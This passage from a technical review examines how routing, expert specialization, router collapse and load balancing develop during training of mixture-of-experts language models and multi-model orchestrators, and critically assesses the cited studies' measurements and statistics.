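A saturation of 60% means that expert choices were settling ahead of the outputs only if the outputs were further from their final state at that point. OLMoE's benchmark scores probably were. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints of the model, about 120,000 steps apart, after briefly fine-tuning each one to follow instructions. Accuracy was unstable at first and began to rise steadily only later. Some scores were still changing at the end of training. Over the last 100 billion tokens, the share of coding problems solved within ten attempts rose from 18.9% to 22.4%, although accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions, rose only from 49.0% to 49.8%.

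Loss gives a different impression. Kang and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a FLAME-MoE model's final loss from N, the number of parameters it uses per token, and D, the number of training tokens:

loss = 148.4/N^0.2797 + 3,269,017/D^0.7155 + 2.242

For the largest model, this equation gives a loss of 2.76 nats after the full 23.1 billion tokens and 2.84 after half of them. Loss at the midpoint was probably within about 0.1 nats of its final value, while up to 30% of the expert choices in most layers still differed from the final ones. The loss estimate is rough because the equation describes finished models and the learning rate in this run did not fall until the last tenth of training. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that routing settled well before average prediction quality did.

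Neither comparison is very satisfactory, because expert agreement and loss have no common unit. A better measure of behavior would be the share of tokens for which a checkpoint and the final model make the same top prediction. Like expert agreement, it is measured against the final model and has a maximum of 100%, so researchers could plot the two on the same axis. None of the three saturation analyses includes it.

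The sigmoid experiment offers some evidence on whether early settling matters for behavior. Without shared experts, which process every token, the sigmoid models ended with a loss only 0.0015 nats lower than the softmax models at the smaller size and 0.005 nats lower at the larger one. Their average benchmark accuracy was 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points higher, respectively. The sigmoid models also reached a given benchmark score sooner, so routing and behavior both sped up, and the comparison doesn't show which settled first.

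### Measures that work during training

A developer can compare each checkpoint with the one before it instead of with the final model. Nguyen and colleagues define the router change rate as

change rate(t) = average over all tokens of |E(t+1) \ E(t)| / k

which is the share of expert choices at one checkpoint that were absent from the previous one. In the example above, three of the eight experts are new, so the change rate would be 37.5% if those were neighboring checkpoints.

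Even with a low change rate, routing can change a lot over many checkpoints. If 2% of choices changed at random between each checkpoint and the next, only about 13% would go 100 checkpoints without changing. The first layer of the larger models may be an example. It approached its final routing much more slowly than the other layers, but its change rate was only slightly different from theirs, as we would expect if its routing drifted slowly in one direction. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that the layer's routing is stable.

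*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) used a similar measure in models with 80 million parameters, counting how often a token kept the same top expert over 200 steps. Agreement started near chance and rose early in training. It rose further when the models saw the same data more often, up to about 16 or 32 repetitions, after which routing seemed to become less stable. In larger models, dropout made routing more stable but the experts less specialized, so stable routing does not necessarily mean that the experts have taken on distinct roles.

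### Neurons keep changing inside stable experts

An expert is itself a network with many neurons, and its role can change while it keeps receiving the same tokens. Zhou and colleagues tracked this through the training of OLMoE and OpenMoE. They scored each neuron's importance on a set of texts as

importance = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

where p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, the sum runs over all tokens, and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights through which the neuron affects the expert's output. An expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' scores.

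An expert's total importance can stay constant while the importance of its individual neurons changes. Suppose expert A has neurons with importance 5 and 1, and expert B has neurons with importance 3 and 2. If the scores later become 1 and 5 in A and 2 and 3 in B, the totals are still 6 and 5, but the ranking of the four neurons has reversed.

The researchers compared rankings between neighboring pretraining checkpoints.

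| Median rank correlation | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, neighboring checkpoints | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Neurons, neighboring checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Neurons, first and last checkpoints | 0.337 | 0.450 |

The small changes in neuron rankings between neighboring checkpoints added up to a large one over the whole run. Part of the difference between experts and neurons arises because random changes in individual neurons partly cancel when summed. But random variation between texts can't explain most of the largest changes in OLMoE, because 89% of the neurons that changed most changed in the same direction on a second set of texts.

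Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the neuron rankings changed only because routing did. They selected intervals in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the rankings still changed noticeably. On new text, 209 of 240 such intervals in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. This is good evidence of change inside the experts, but routing load measures only each expert's total work, so two experts could swap many tokens without affecting it.

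Some of this finer structure, the division of neurons by subject, formed early. After 20 billion tokens, the most important neurons for a subject, such as mathematics or medicine, already overlapped far more between two samples from that subject than between samples from different subjects. This remained true as training continued, although the importance of individual neurons kept changing.

Fine-tuning can change behavior a great deal without a comparable change in these measures. When Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE on instructions, its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 3.0% to 40.5%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 16.6% to 43.3%. The balance of work among experts hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.99 for experts and 0.97 for neurons across the same stage of training. A developer who took stable routing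 as a sign that a model's dispositions had settled could therefore easily be wrong. These measures average over many tokens, though, and could miss a change that affects only a few.

### When specialization weakens

Specialization can also decline after it has formed. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on English and then German. They tested whether its routers treated three kinds of word differently: irregular forms, words with regular grammatical endings or agreement, and words that join or organize clauses. They measured the mutual information between word category and expert, which is zero when routing is the same for every category and higher the better the expert predicts the category.

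Mutual information rose quickly in the first epochs and then leveled off. After epoch 8 it fell in all four layers with experts, then leveled off again. The entropy of expert use increased over the same period. This entropy measures how evenly all the words in a category are spread over the experts, so the router didn't necessarily become less confident in its choice of expert for any single word.

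The decline coincided with the addition of German to the training data. The model was trained only on English for eight epochs, then German made up 20% of the examples in epoch 9 and 50% by epoch 15. The most natural explanation is that the routers had to adjust to the new language. The result shows that early specialization can weaken when the data change, but it gives no reason to expect a decline when the data stay the same. OpenMoE's routing persisted through a change in its data, perhaps because the mixture had included code from the beginning.

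It would have been hard to infer the model's specialization from its behavior. A model trained on both languages from the start ended with a mutual information of 0.260 in the most specialized layer, compared with 0.115 for the model trained on English first. Yet they predicted the next token correctly at similar rates, 29.7% and 29.0%. With a second random seed, the mutual information values were much closer, at 0.113 and 0.089.

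In a control run, Gopinath and colleagues froze the routers at their random starting values and trained everything else. Mutual information still reached 0.027, compared with 0.002 for random routing. This shows that a router's choices depend on the activations it receives as well as on its own weights, so tokens can change experts even after the router has stopped learning.

### Pathways after the loss has leveled off

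Li and colleagues studied routing across all of OLMoE's layers. They defined a pathway for each piece of text rather than for each token. In every layer, they averaged the router's weights over the text's tokens, ranked the experts by average weight, and kept the top ones until their combined weight passed 0.7. The pathway is the list of these experts from the first layer to the last.

They then measure two things. The first is the edit distance between the pathways of two texts, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In a two-layer model, one text might have the pathway 3, 1, 5 in the first layer and 9, 1 in the second, while another has 3, 5 and then 9, 2. Deleting the first 1 and changing the second 1 to a 2 makes the pathways identical, so the distance is 2. The order of the experts counts, so the distance can be above zero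 even when two texts use the same experts with slightly different weights.

The second measure, pathway consistency, compares neighboring layers for a single text. A router scores tokens using a list of weights for each expert. Li and colleagues average these lists within each layer, giving more weight to the experts the text uses most, and calculate the cosine similarity between each layer's average and the next layer's. Their printed formula subtracts the result from one, so lower values would mean more consistency, but they report their results as though higher values did.

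The researchers applied both measures to training texts that the model had "memorized", meaning that the loss on the text had fallen below a limit and stayed within 0.05 nats of its final value. For one subject they tried limits from 1.5 to 2.0 nats per token. At 2.0 nats, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of only 14%, so a "memorized" text is one whose loss was fairly low and had stopped changing, not necessarily one the model could recite.

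Early in pretraining, most texts had nearly identical pathways. The pathways moved apart as the model learned, then moved closer together again after the loss on those texts had leveled off. Consistency between layers also kept improving. The edit distance between pathways fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last layer. It did not decline steadily for pairs of one math text and one code text, so the model wasn't just using the same experts for everything. The researchers describe the delay between a settled loss and better benchmark scores as a local form of grokking.

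Benchmark accuracy followed both measures closely, as these correlations show.

| Subject | Edit distance | Consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense questions | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

These numbers are less impressive than they look because they come from so few checkpoints. Li and colleagues had ten and used only those from after accuracy began its sustained rise. The rank correlations they also report suggest that this left only four to six per subject. For commonsense questions, for example, the rank correlation is 0.9747, the value that five checkpoints in perfect order with one tie would give.

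With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily over time will be strongly correlated. If accuracy rose from 30% to 33%, 37%, 39% and 41% over five checkpoints, its correlation with the checkpoint number would be 0.99. The table shows that pathways and accuracy were both still changing after the loss had nearly stopped. It doesn't show that pathways would predict accuracy any better than the checkpoint number would. It also doesn't show whether pathways or accuracy changed first, because each correlation compares values from the same checkpoint.

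Li and colleagues recommend both measures for monitoring a model during training. Edit distance compares texts within one checkpoint, so unlike saturation, it doesn't require the final model. But the researchers used the final model to decide which texts counted as memorized. A developer would have to choose the texts another way and check that the same trends appeared.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect shared pathways to help. For a simplified model with a single layer of experts, they derive an upper limit on the error on new data. One part of this limit grows with the effective dimension,

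d = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

where λ sets how strongly training penalizes complex solutions and the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between training examples. Two examples count as similar if they use the same experts and those experts treat them alike. With two examples and λ = 0.1, d is 0.95 if the examples are identical in this sense and 1.82 if they use entirely different experts. But the derivation assumes a router that never changes, so it can't explain why the pathways in OLMoE became more alike during training.

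The continuing changes in pathways are compatible with early saturation, because saturation measures only whether an expert is among a token's top eight, while pathways also depend on the experts' weights. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the router's probabilities can keep changing even at 100% saturation. Suppose a text always uses experts A, B and C, with average weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at one checkpoint and 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 at a later one. Its pathway in that layer changes from A, B to C, B, although the set of experts is the same.

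Even in the OLMoE layers that saturated fastest, about one in five expert choices at 40% of pretraining still differed from the final choice. In both studies, routing took longest to settle in the early layers. OLMoE's first layer was by far the slowest to saturate, and Li and colleagues found that routing in the first four layers changed the most after the loss had leveled off.

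## When one expert takes over: router collapse

In router collapse, the router sends most tokens to one or a few experts, and the others hardly learn. A developer can detect this during training from the share of tokens each expert receives, whereas measuring router saturation requires the final model. Uneven shares would be a useful early warning if they appeared well before loss or accuracy got worse.

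### How a small advantage grows

*Robust Experts* (2025), which tested mixture-of-experts layers in image networks, describes the feedback behind collapse. An expert that happens to receive more inputs early in training gets better updates, so it produces useful outputs sooner and the router selects it more often. When a layer's output is a weighted average of its experts' outputs, each expert's update is also proportional to its weight. If the router gives one expert a weight of 0.95 and another 0.05, the first gets updates 19 times as large, other things being equal.

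Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced this feedback to two experts, A and B, with scores r_A and r_B. The router chooses A with probability

p_A = e^(r_A/T) / (e^(r_A/T) + e^(r_B/T))

where a higher temperature T makes the router less decisive. After each batch, each expert's score changes by

η × (a × share of tokens − γ × score)

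Here a is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is how quickly old scores fade, and η is the step size. The experts don't learn in this model, and the reinforcement stands in for their improvement.

If T, γ and η are all 1, the old score cancels out and each expert's new score is its share of the tokens multiplied by a. Suppose A happens to start with a score of 0.2 and B with a score of 0, so that A gets 55% of the tokens. With a = 3, the new scores are 1.65 and 1.35, and A's share rises to 57.4%. The next updates continue as follows.

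| Updates | A's share, a = 3 | A's share, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 60.9% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 79.1% | 50.2% |
| 6 | 85.1% | 50.1% |

With a = 3, A's share eventually levels off at 93%. With a = 1, the scores fade faster than the reinforcement builds them up, and the experts return to equal shares. Any small difference between the experts grows when a is above the threshold of 2γT.

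A takeover is also hard to reverse. With a = 4 and γ and T still at 1, Kiselev's formula implies that B would need a constant bonus of more than 1.07 in every update to displace A, which got ahead without one.

### When a suppressed expert can recover

In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) let the experts learn as well. In their model, each expert outputs a point, the router's probabilities determine a weighted average of these points, and the loss is the squared distance from that average to a target.

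The first simulations kept the experts fixed. In one example, the experts sit at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.35, −0.20). No weighted average of the experts can have a negative second coordinate, so the best the router can do is (0.35, 0), which takes 65% of the first expert, 35% of the second and none of the third. When the router started from equal probabilities, the third expert's probability fell to about 0.16% by the end of the simulation. By then, 578 of 600 random starts had settled on the same two experts. Concentrating on two experts lowers the loss here, and the change is visible in the output, because the output's second coordinate equals the third expert's probability.

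If the experts learn slowly compared with the router, the router follows nearly the same path for a while, so it can still push an expert's probability close to zero. But as long as the experts learn at all, the error eventually shrinks to zero, and the router stops changing before any expert's probability reaches zero. This guarantee is weak in practice because the minimum probability it ensures becomes tiny when experts learn slowly, and because the proof assumes a single target for all inputs.

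Even when using a suppressed expert more would reduce the loss, the router is slow to bring it back. With two experts, the suppressed expert's probability p grows at a rate of

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

where Δ measures how much better it would be to use that expert than the other. One factor of p appears because a rarely used expert barely affects the output, so its score gets a small gradient. The other appears because a given change in the score moves a small probability less than a large one. With Δ = 1, recovering to 5% takes 42 units of time from a probability of 1%, but 494 from 0.1%.

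Recovery can be much faster with three or more experts. If the experts the router favors most also increase the loss most, the router shifts probability away from them, and the suppressed expert gains some. The recovery time then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so recovery from 0.1% takes about 2.4 times as long as from 1%. Simulations matched both formulas closely, but Xu and colleagues designed the simulated gradients to meet each formula's conditions. They did not estimate which formula fits a real transformer.

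They did test recovery in one model, a six-layer transformer trained on news articles with eight experts per layer, two experts per token and no load balancing. After about 30,000 steps, they held down the probability of one lightly used expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps. They then set each of these experts' average probability to between 0.5% and 4% and trained for another 1,024 steps. An expert counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

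In a second version of each run, the researchers removed part of the router's training signal. They picked the news category that used the suppressed expert most and averaged that category's gradients for this expert and the most-used other expert, so articles in that category could no longer push the router toward one of these experts over the other.

| Starting probability | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, signal removed |
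|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 2% | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 4% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

Removing the signal lengthened the average recovery time by 44.25 steps (95% confidence interval 31.25 to 57.50), from 796.25 to 840.50. When the researchers also limited how many tokens each expert could accept, the increase was 59.00 steps, from 810.50 to 869.50. These averages count an expert that never recovered as taking 1,024 steps, so they understate the true times. The overall recovery rate fell only from 44.5% to 35.9%, so the signal helps, but most of the experts that recovered under normal training would probably have done so without it.

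The 5% threshold is low, because an equal share among eight experts would be 12.5%. Only 6.6% of the suppressed experts reached an 8% share under normal training. But in separate runs where Xu and colleagues stopped suppressing the experts, 24 of 32 recovered to 5% within 1,024 steps, and 29 of 32 did so with the limit on tokens. A developer who treated every suppressed expert as lost would raise many false alarms. These experiments don't show how collapse begins, because the researchers caused the suppression themselves.

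### Experts may have to differ first

Two theory papers from 2025 describe experts that begin to specialize before the router does, whereas collapse makes it look as though the router settles first and the experts adapt to it. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, study a prediction task in which the inputs come from several clusters, each with its own rule. They first train only the experts, which start with different random weights and begin to specialize slightly in different clusters. They then train the router, which learns from these differences to send each cluster to experts that suit it.

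Kawata and colleagues built this order into their training procedure, so their proof shows that the order works, but not that ordinary training follows it. In the second half of the procedure, they reset the experts to random weights and retrained them under the routing already learned, so there the routing settled first.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, trained a router and experts together to imitate another mixture-of-experts network. They proved that each expert and its router weights come to match a counterpart in the other network, one pair after another, and they describe the experts as guiding the router. Their theorem gives times by which an expert and its router weights have both matched, but not how much earlier the expert does so. Their router scores each expert separately, so a gain for one expert isn't automatically a loss for another, as it would be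 with softmax. In a simulation with 25 experts and only five to imitate, five experts found a match and the other 20 were superfluous, so unused experts don't always indicate a problem.

An older proof, in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022), also begins with a stage where the experts diverge from one another before the router learns where to send each input. It avoids the feedback behind collapse by rescaling the updates so that an expert with few tokens learns as fast as one with many.

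Experts have to differ before the router can learn, because if they all gave the same output, changing their probabilities would not change the loss. Random starting weights already make them differ slightly, and that may be enough for routing to start settling. The theory is therefore compatible with the early settling of routing in OLMoE and similar models. Measurements at step 5,000 come too late to show whether the experts diverged before routing settled.

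### The load-balancing loss

Developers usually try to prevent collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss:

balancing loss = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the balancing loss is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert receives every token with a probability of 1, the loss is 4 × (1 × 1) = 4. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens with an average probability of 0.55, and the other three each get 10% with an average probability of 0.15, the loss is 1.72.

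Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times this penalty, which lowers the router's probabilities for busy experts. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), a larger λ evens out the loads but can harm the main task when balancing conflicts with specialization. In Kiselev's model, this kind of negative feedback reduces the reinforcement a. When γ and T are both 1, lowering a from 3 to 2 is enough to stop small differences from growing.

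The penalty doesn't always work. In the image networks of *Robust Experts*, some of the eight experts received almost no inputs despite the penalty. A penalty based on entropy spread the inputs more evenly.

A router can have a low balancing loss and still be certain which expert to choose for each token. If four tokens go to four different experts, each with a probability of 1, the balancing loss is 1 even though the entropy of every routing decision is zero. *Tying the Loop* (2026) uses the average entropy of routing decisions to track router health, and treats low entropy as a sign that the router is committing to few experts. That interpretation would be wrong in this example, because all four experts are used equally. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) measures uneven loads and weak router preferences separately.

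### Nobody has measured a lead over loss or accuracy

None of these studies reports how many steps pass between the first sign of concentration and any worsening in loss or accuracy. The survey *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026) notes that statistics on expert use show concentration only after it has occurred. It mentions proposals for earlier indicators, including one based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, but doesn't say how much earlier they would detect concentration.

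Router collapse may barely reduce accuracy. Kiselev trained small networks with two experts to recognize handwritten digits, varying how strongly the router was biased toward one expert. When the experts were too small to handle the task well alone, accuracy fell as the loads became more uneven. When one expert was large enough to handle the task alone, collapse hardly affected accuracy. These results compare finished networks, so they don't show whether the loads or accuracy changed first during training.

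*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found a similar mismatch in emotion recognition. A change to the network raised average routing entropy from 0.241 to 0.537, on a scale where 0 means the router uses one expert and 1 means it uses all equally. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The routing figures come from only three seeds, but the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

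The lead is also hard to define, because a model with a collapsed router can keep improving, only less than it would with healthy routing. Suppose its loss falls steadily to 3.0 when healthy routing would have brought it to 2.9. Its loss curve alone would not show when the harm began. To find out, researchers would need to train a matched model with healthy routing and record when the two loss curves separate.

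### Balanced experts can still be redundant

Load balancing removes the imbalance that would have been a warning sign. If the penalty keeps every expert equally busy, the loads look healthy whether or not the experts have learned different things from one another. *How to Loop MoE* notes that routing can be balanced and confident even when the experts are identical.

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure the difference. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with largely distinct scripts, including German, Korean, Thai and Arabic. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, so four experts could specialize in each language. They also trained comparison models with a reference router that sent language-specific tokens only to that language's four experts. These models had a lower loss than any model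 that learned its own routing.

They used two measures:

utilization = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N)

purity = average over experts of the largest share of an expert's tokens that come from one language

With four experts and loads of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, utilization is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.55. Utilization is 1 when the loads are equal. Purity counts only language-specific tokens. An expert that gets 80% of these from German texts scores 0.8, and one that gets equal amounts from all eight languages scores 0.125. Random routing would therefore give nearly perfect utilization and almost the lowest possible purity.

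Falke and colleagues compared 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope, meaning the number of text sequences over which the loads have to balance. Scope mattered most. Each sequence was in one language, so balancing within a single sequence pushed the router to spread a German text across all 32 experts, and stronger balancing raised utilization but lowered purity. Balancing over many sequences allowed both to be high. The choice of method made little difference once the scope was large enough.

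The researchers then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary text. All of them had a utilization of about 0.96, but those that balanced over more sequences had a clearly lower loss, especially on specialized text such as scientific papers and mathematics. Better specialization probably explains the lower loss, though Falke and colleagues could not measure purity in these models because ordinary text has no such clear divisions.

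In the small models, utilization and purity leveled off after 25% to 30% of training, or 5,000 to 6,000 steps. The researchers don't report when the loss leveled off, so this doesn't show that routing settled first either. But the routing measures did give early evidence of which scopes would work better in a larger model. Across the 98 combinations, a score combining utilization and purity had a rank correlation of −0.80 with loss on the eight-language data, but only −0.28 with loss when the same small models were trained on ordinary text. The small models' loss on ordinary text was therefore a poor guide to which routing worked best, whereas the larger scopes scored better on the routing measures and also did better in a model 35 times the size.

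## A trained orchestrator that favors some models before it routes decisively

Some systems route problems between whole language models instead of between experts inside one network. The router in such a system, called an orchestrator, decides which model works on a problem first, which one continues, and when to stop. Like a collapsing router, it can end up sending most of the work to a few models. In *Disentangling Causal Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) report that their orchestrator often concentrated on a few models before its routing became confident. They interpret this as learning which models to rely on before learning how confidently to route. Unlike router saturation, both of their measures are available during training, but the evidence that concentration comes before confidence is weak.

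### How the orchestrator passes work along

The orchestrator chose among ten language models with frozen weights: four copies of LLaMA 3.1, three of Qwen3 and three of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters. Copies of the same model differed mainly in temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

For each problem, all ten models begin an answer, and a small frozen encoder turns the first 512 tokens of each into a list of numbers. The orchestrator uses these numbers to compute a transition matrix C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the probability of passing the problem from model i to model j. Each row sums to one. Another component chooses the first model. Each later model receives the previous model's response and can correct it or add to it.

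Ghosh and colleagues trained the orchestrator for five epochs on each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and MMLU. They also rewarded it for agreeing with a larger language model, which they removed for testing.

### Measuring centralization and confidence

A model's incoming mass is the total probability with which the other models pass problems to it:

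uⱼ = Σ Cᵢⱼ, summed over all i except j

Centralization is the Gini coefficient of these masses. For n models with an average incoming mass of ū,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²ū)

G is zero when all models have the same incoming mass. When one of n models receives all the mass, G is (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for four models and 0.9 for ten. Ghosh and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the rows of C. Low entropy means high confidence in which model should come next, not in the answer.

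Suppose there are four models and every row of C is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Model 1 receives 0.4 from each of the other three, or 1.2 in total, and each of the others receives 0.6. The average is 0.75. Model 1's total differs from each of the other three by 0.6, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 3.6/(2 × 16 × 0.75) = 0.15. The row entropy is 1.33 nats, which is still 96% of its maximum of ln 4.

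| Transition probabilities | Gini coefficient | Row entropy, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every row is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 100% |
| Every row is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.15 | 96% |
| Every row is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 | 68% |
| Every row is (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0% |
| Each model passes only to the next in a ring | 0 | 0% |

In the ring, routing is completely confident but not centralized at all, so neither measure forces the other to change.

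When routing does concentrate on one model, though, the Gini coefficient responds sooner than entropy. If every row gives model 1 a probability of p and splits the rest evenly, the coefficient is p − 0.25, whereas entropy hardly falls at first. Suppose p rises steadily from 0.25 to 1 over a training run. The Gini coefficient reaches half its maximum at p = 0.625, halfway through the run, but entropy falls to half its maximum only at p = 0.81, about three-quarters of the way through. Centralization therefore seems to lead by about a quarter of the run, even though both measures depend only on p. Exact-match scoring can create a lead in the same way.

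### An onset compared with a settling point

Ghosh and colleagues report that "in several cases" centralization increased before row entropy had fully stabilized. This compares when one measure started changing with when the other settled. Even if both measures changed gradually over exactly the same period, centralization would start increasing before row entropy stabilized. A fair test would compare when both started changing or when both settled, and would need checkpoints more often than once per epoch.

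The pattern also varied between tasks. Row entropy fell early and clearly on GSM8K and more gradually on HumanEval. On MMLU it fell and then rose again, so it is hard to say when confidence settled.

### The sparsity schedule

The training procedure itself pushes the orchestrator to concentrate on fewer models, because a schedule reduces the number of active models from ten to one. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the early rise in centralization to this schedule. If they are right, the order of events reflects their training design more than how orchestrators learn. The schedule also depends on a running average of how confidently the orchestrator selects models, so one kind of confidence helps drive the concentration. This doesn't fit well with the idea that confidence comes last.

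Several terms in the training loss also affect the two measures. One penalizes row entropy directly. Another pulls the orchestrator's early preferences toward those implied by the larger language model, so some of these preferences may come from that model. A diversity term rewards distributing work across models.

A fourth term encourages Cᵢⱼ and Cⱼᵢ to be equal, which works against centralization. If the matrix were symmetric, its columns would sum to one, as its rows do. Models could then differ in incoming mass only if they differed in how often they passed a problem to themselves. Because the terms push in different directions, the order in which the two measures change could depend on the terms' weights. The paper's ablations replace the transition matrix, fix the order of the models, remove a model, or use only part of the routing signal, but none removes the schedule.

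An orchestrator can also become centralized without such a schedule. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding the quality of the final answer and penalizing the computation used. Communication gradually concentrated on a few "hub" agents, especially in a pool of larger models. That pool's average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.69 to 0.77 over training.

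But the cost penalty also favors using fewer or cheaper models. Dang and colleagues note that without it, the system goes back to large-scale collaboration, so here too the training objective probably explains much of the concentration. They measured how densely the agents were connected and how often work returned to an earlier agent, but not how confident each routing decision was, so their results can't show whether centralization or confidence comes first.

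### Early favorites did not last

There is good reason to expect an orchestrator to learn favorites early. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of choosing a model for each question on five benchmarks. On average, the best five methods were within 0.22 percentage points of each other. Even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect chooser, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one.

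Lu and colleagues conclude that these routers mainly learn which models are strong overall, not which model suits a particular question. On a benchmark with nine models, only 14% of the questions could be answered by three or fewer models, but those questions accounted for 65% of the shortfall. Ten times as much training data, larger encoders and further fine-tuning together raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. Overall strength seems much easier to learn, so an orchestrator might well learn it first. But the study compares finished routers, so it doesn't show the order in which they learned.

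Ghosh and colleagues' figures don't fit this explanation well. They list the probability that the orchestrator would start a HumanEval problem with each model. The table shows three of the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models individually and the four LLaMA copies together.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 (Qwen3) | 0.169 | 0.227 | 0.163 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
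| Model 3 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.354 |
| Model 8 (Qwen3) | 0.068 | 0.007 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.303 |
| Four LLaMA copies together | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.289 | 0.329 | 0.184 |
| Entropy over all ten models, share of maximum | 90% | 84% | 92% | 95% | 78% |

The orchestrator's choices became somewhat more concentrated by epoch 2, spread out again until epoch 4, and then concentrated sharply on a different pair of models. Model 2 was the favorite at epoch 2, with a probability of 0.227, but ended at 0.039. Model 8 was the least likely choice at epoch 2 and finished second. Model 3, the final favorite, was eighth out of ten one epoch earlier.

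The early favorites were not the strongest models either. LLaMA solved 60% of HumanEval problems alone, compared with 67% for Qwen3 and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Yet the four LLaMA copies' combined share rose slightly between epochs 1 and 2, to more than the 40% expected from random choice, and fell to 18% only by the end of training.

Three of these copies, models 1, 7 and 10, even have identical settings, with a temperature so close to zero that their answers should have been nearly the same. At epoch 2, the orchestrator was 18 times as likely to start with model 10 as with model 7. By epoch 5, the three had similar shares, between 0.044 and 0.065. The early difference therefore probably came from the separate score that the orchestrator learns for each model, not from anything in the models' answers. (Another table in the paper lists ten different combinations of model and temperature, so it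 is not certain that the three were identical.)

These figures cover only the first model in each chain, and the favorites among later models may have been more stable. Still, the figures make it harder to interpret the orchestrator's early preference for some models as an assessment of which models are reliable.

Results from a second pool support the same conclusion. It contained models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so differences in ability should have been easier to learn. Yet centralization was weaker in this pool, especially on MMLU, where the Gini coefficient kept fluctuating. We might expect the opposite if centralization reflected trust in better models. Confidence also took longer to develop. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator had difficulty weighing the ability of large models against the possibility that a small one would be good enough.

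### When the answers improved

The Gini coefficient and row entropy both describe routing, so even if one clearly changed before the other, this would only show the order of two structural changes. To tell whether structure changes before behavior, we also need to know when the answers improved.

Ghosh and colleagues give accuracy by epoch for a smaller pool, with one copy each of LLaMA, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

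| Benchmark | Best single model | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.0% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 72.7% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| HumanEval | 72.4% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| MMLU | 78.2% | 61.1% | 67.3% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 82.7% |

On GSM8K, routing in the ten-model pool became confident early, but most of the accuracy gain came between epochs 3 and 4. This could be a case of structure settling before behavior. The order seems reversed on HumanEval, where 80% of the accuracy gain had come by epoch 2 but the ten-model orchestrator's choice of starting model became concentrated only in epoch 5. Neither comparison is reliable, because the accuracy and routing figures come from different pools.

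The GSM8K results also suggest that, early in training, the orchestrator hadn't yet learned which models to rely on. It scored 72.7% at epoch 3, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 90% alone. An orchestrator that had learned to rely on either one should have scored about 90% too.

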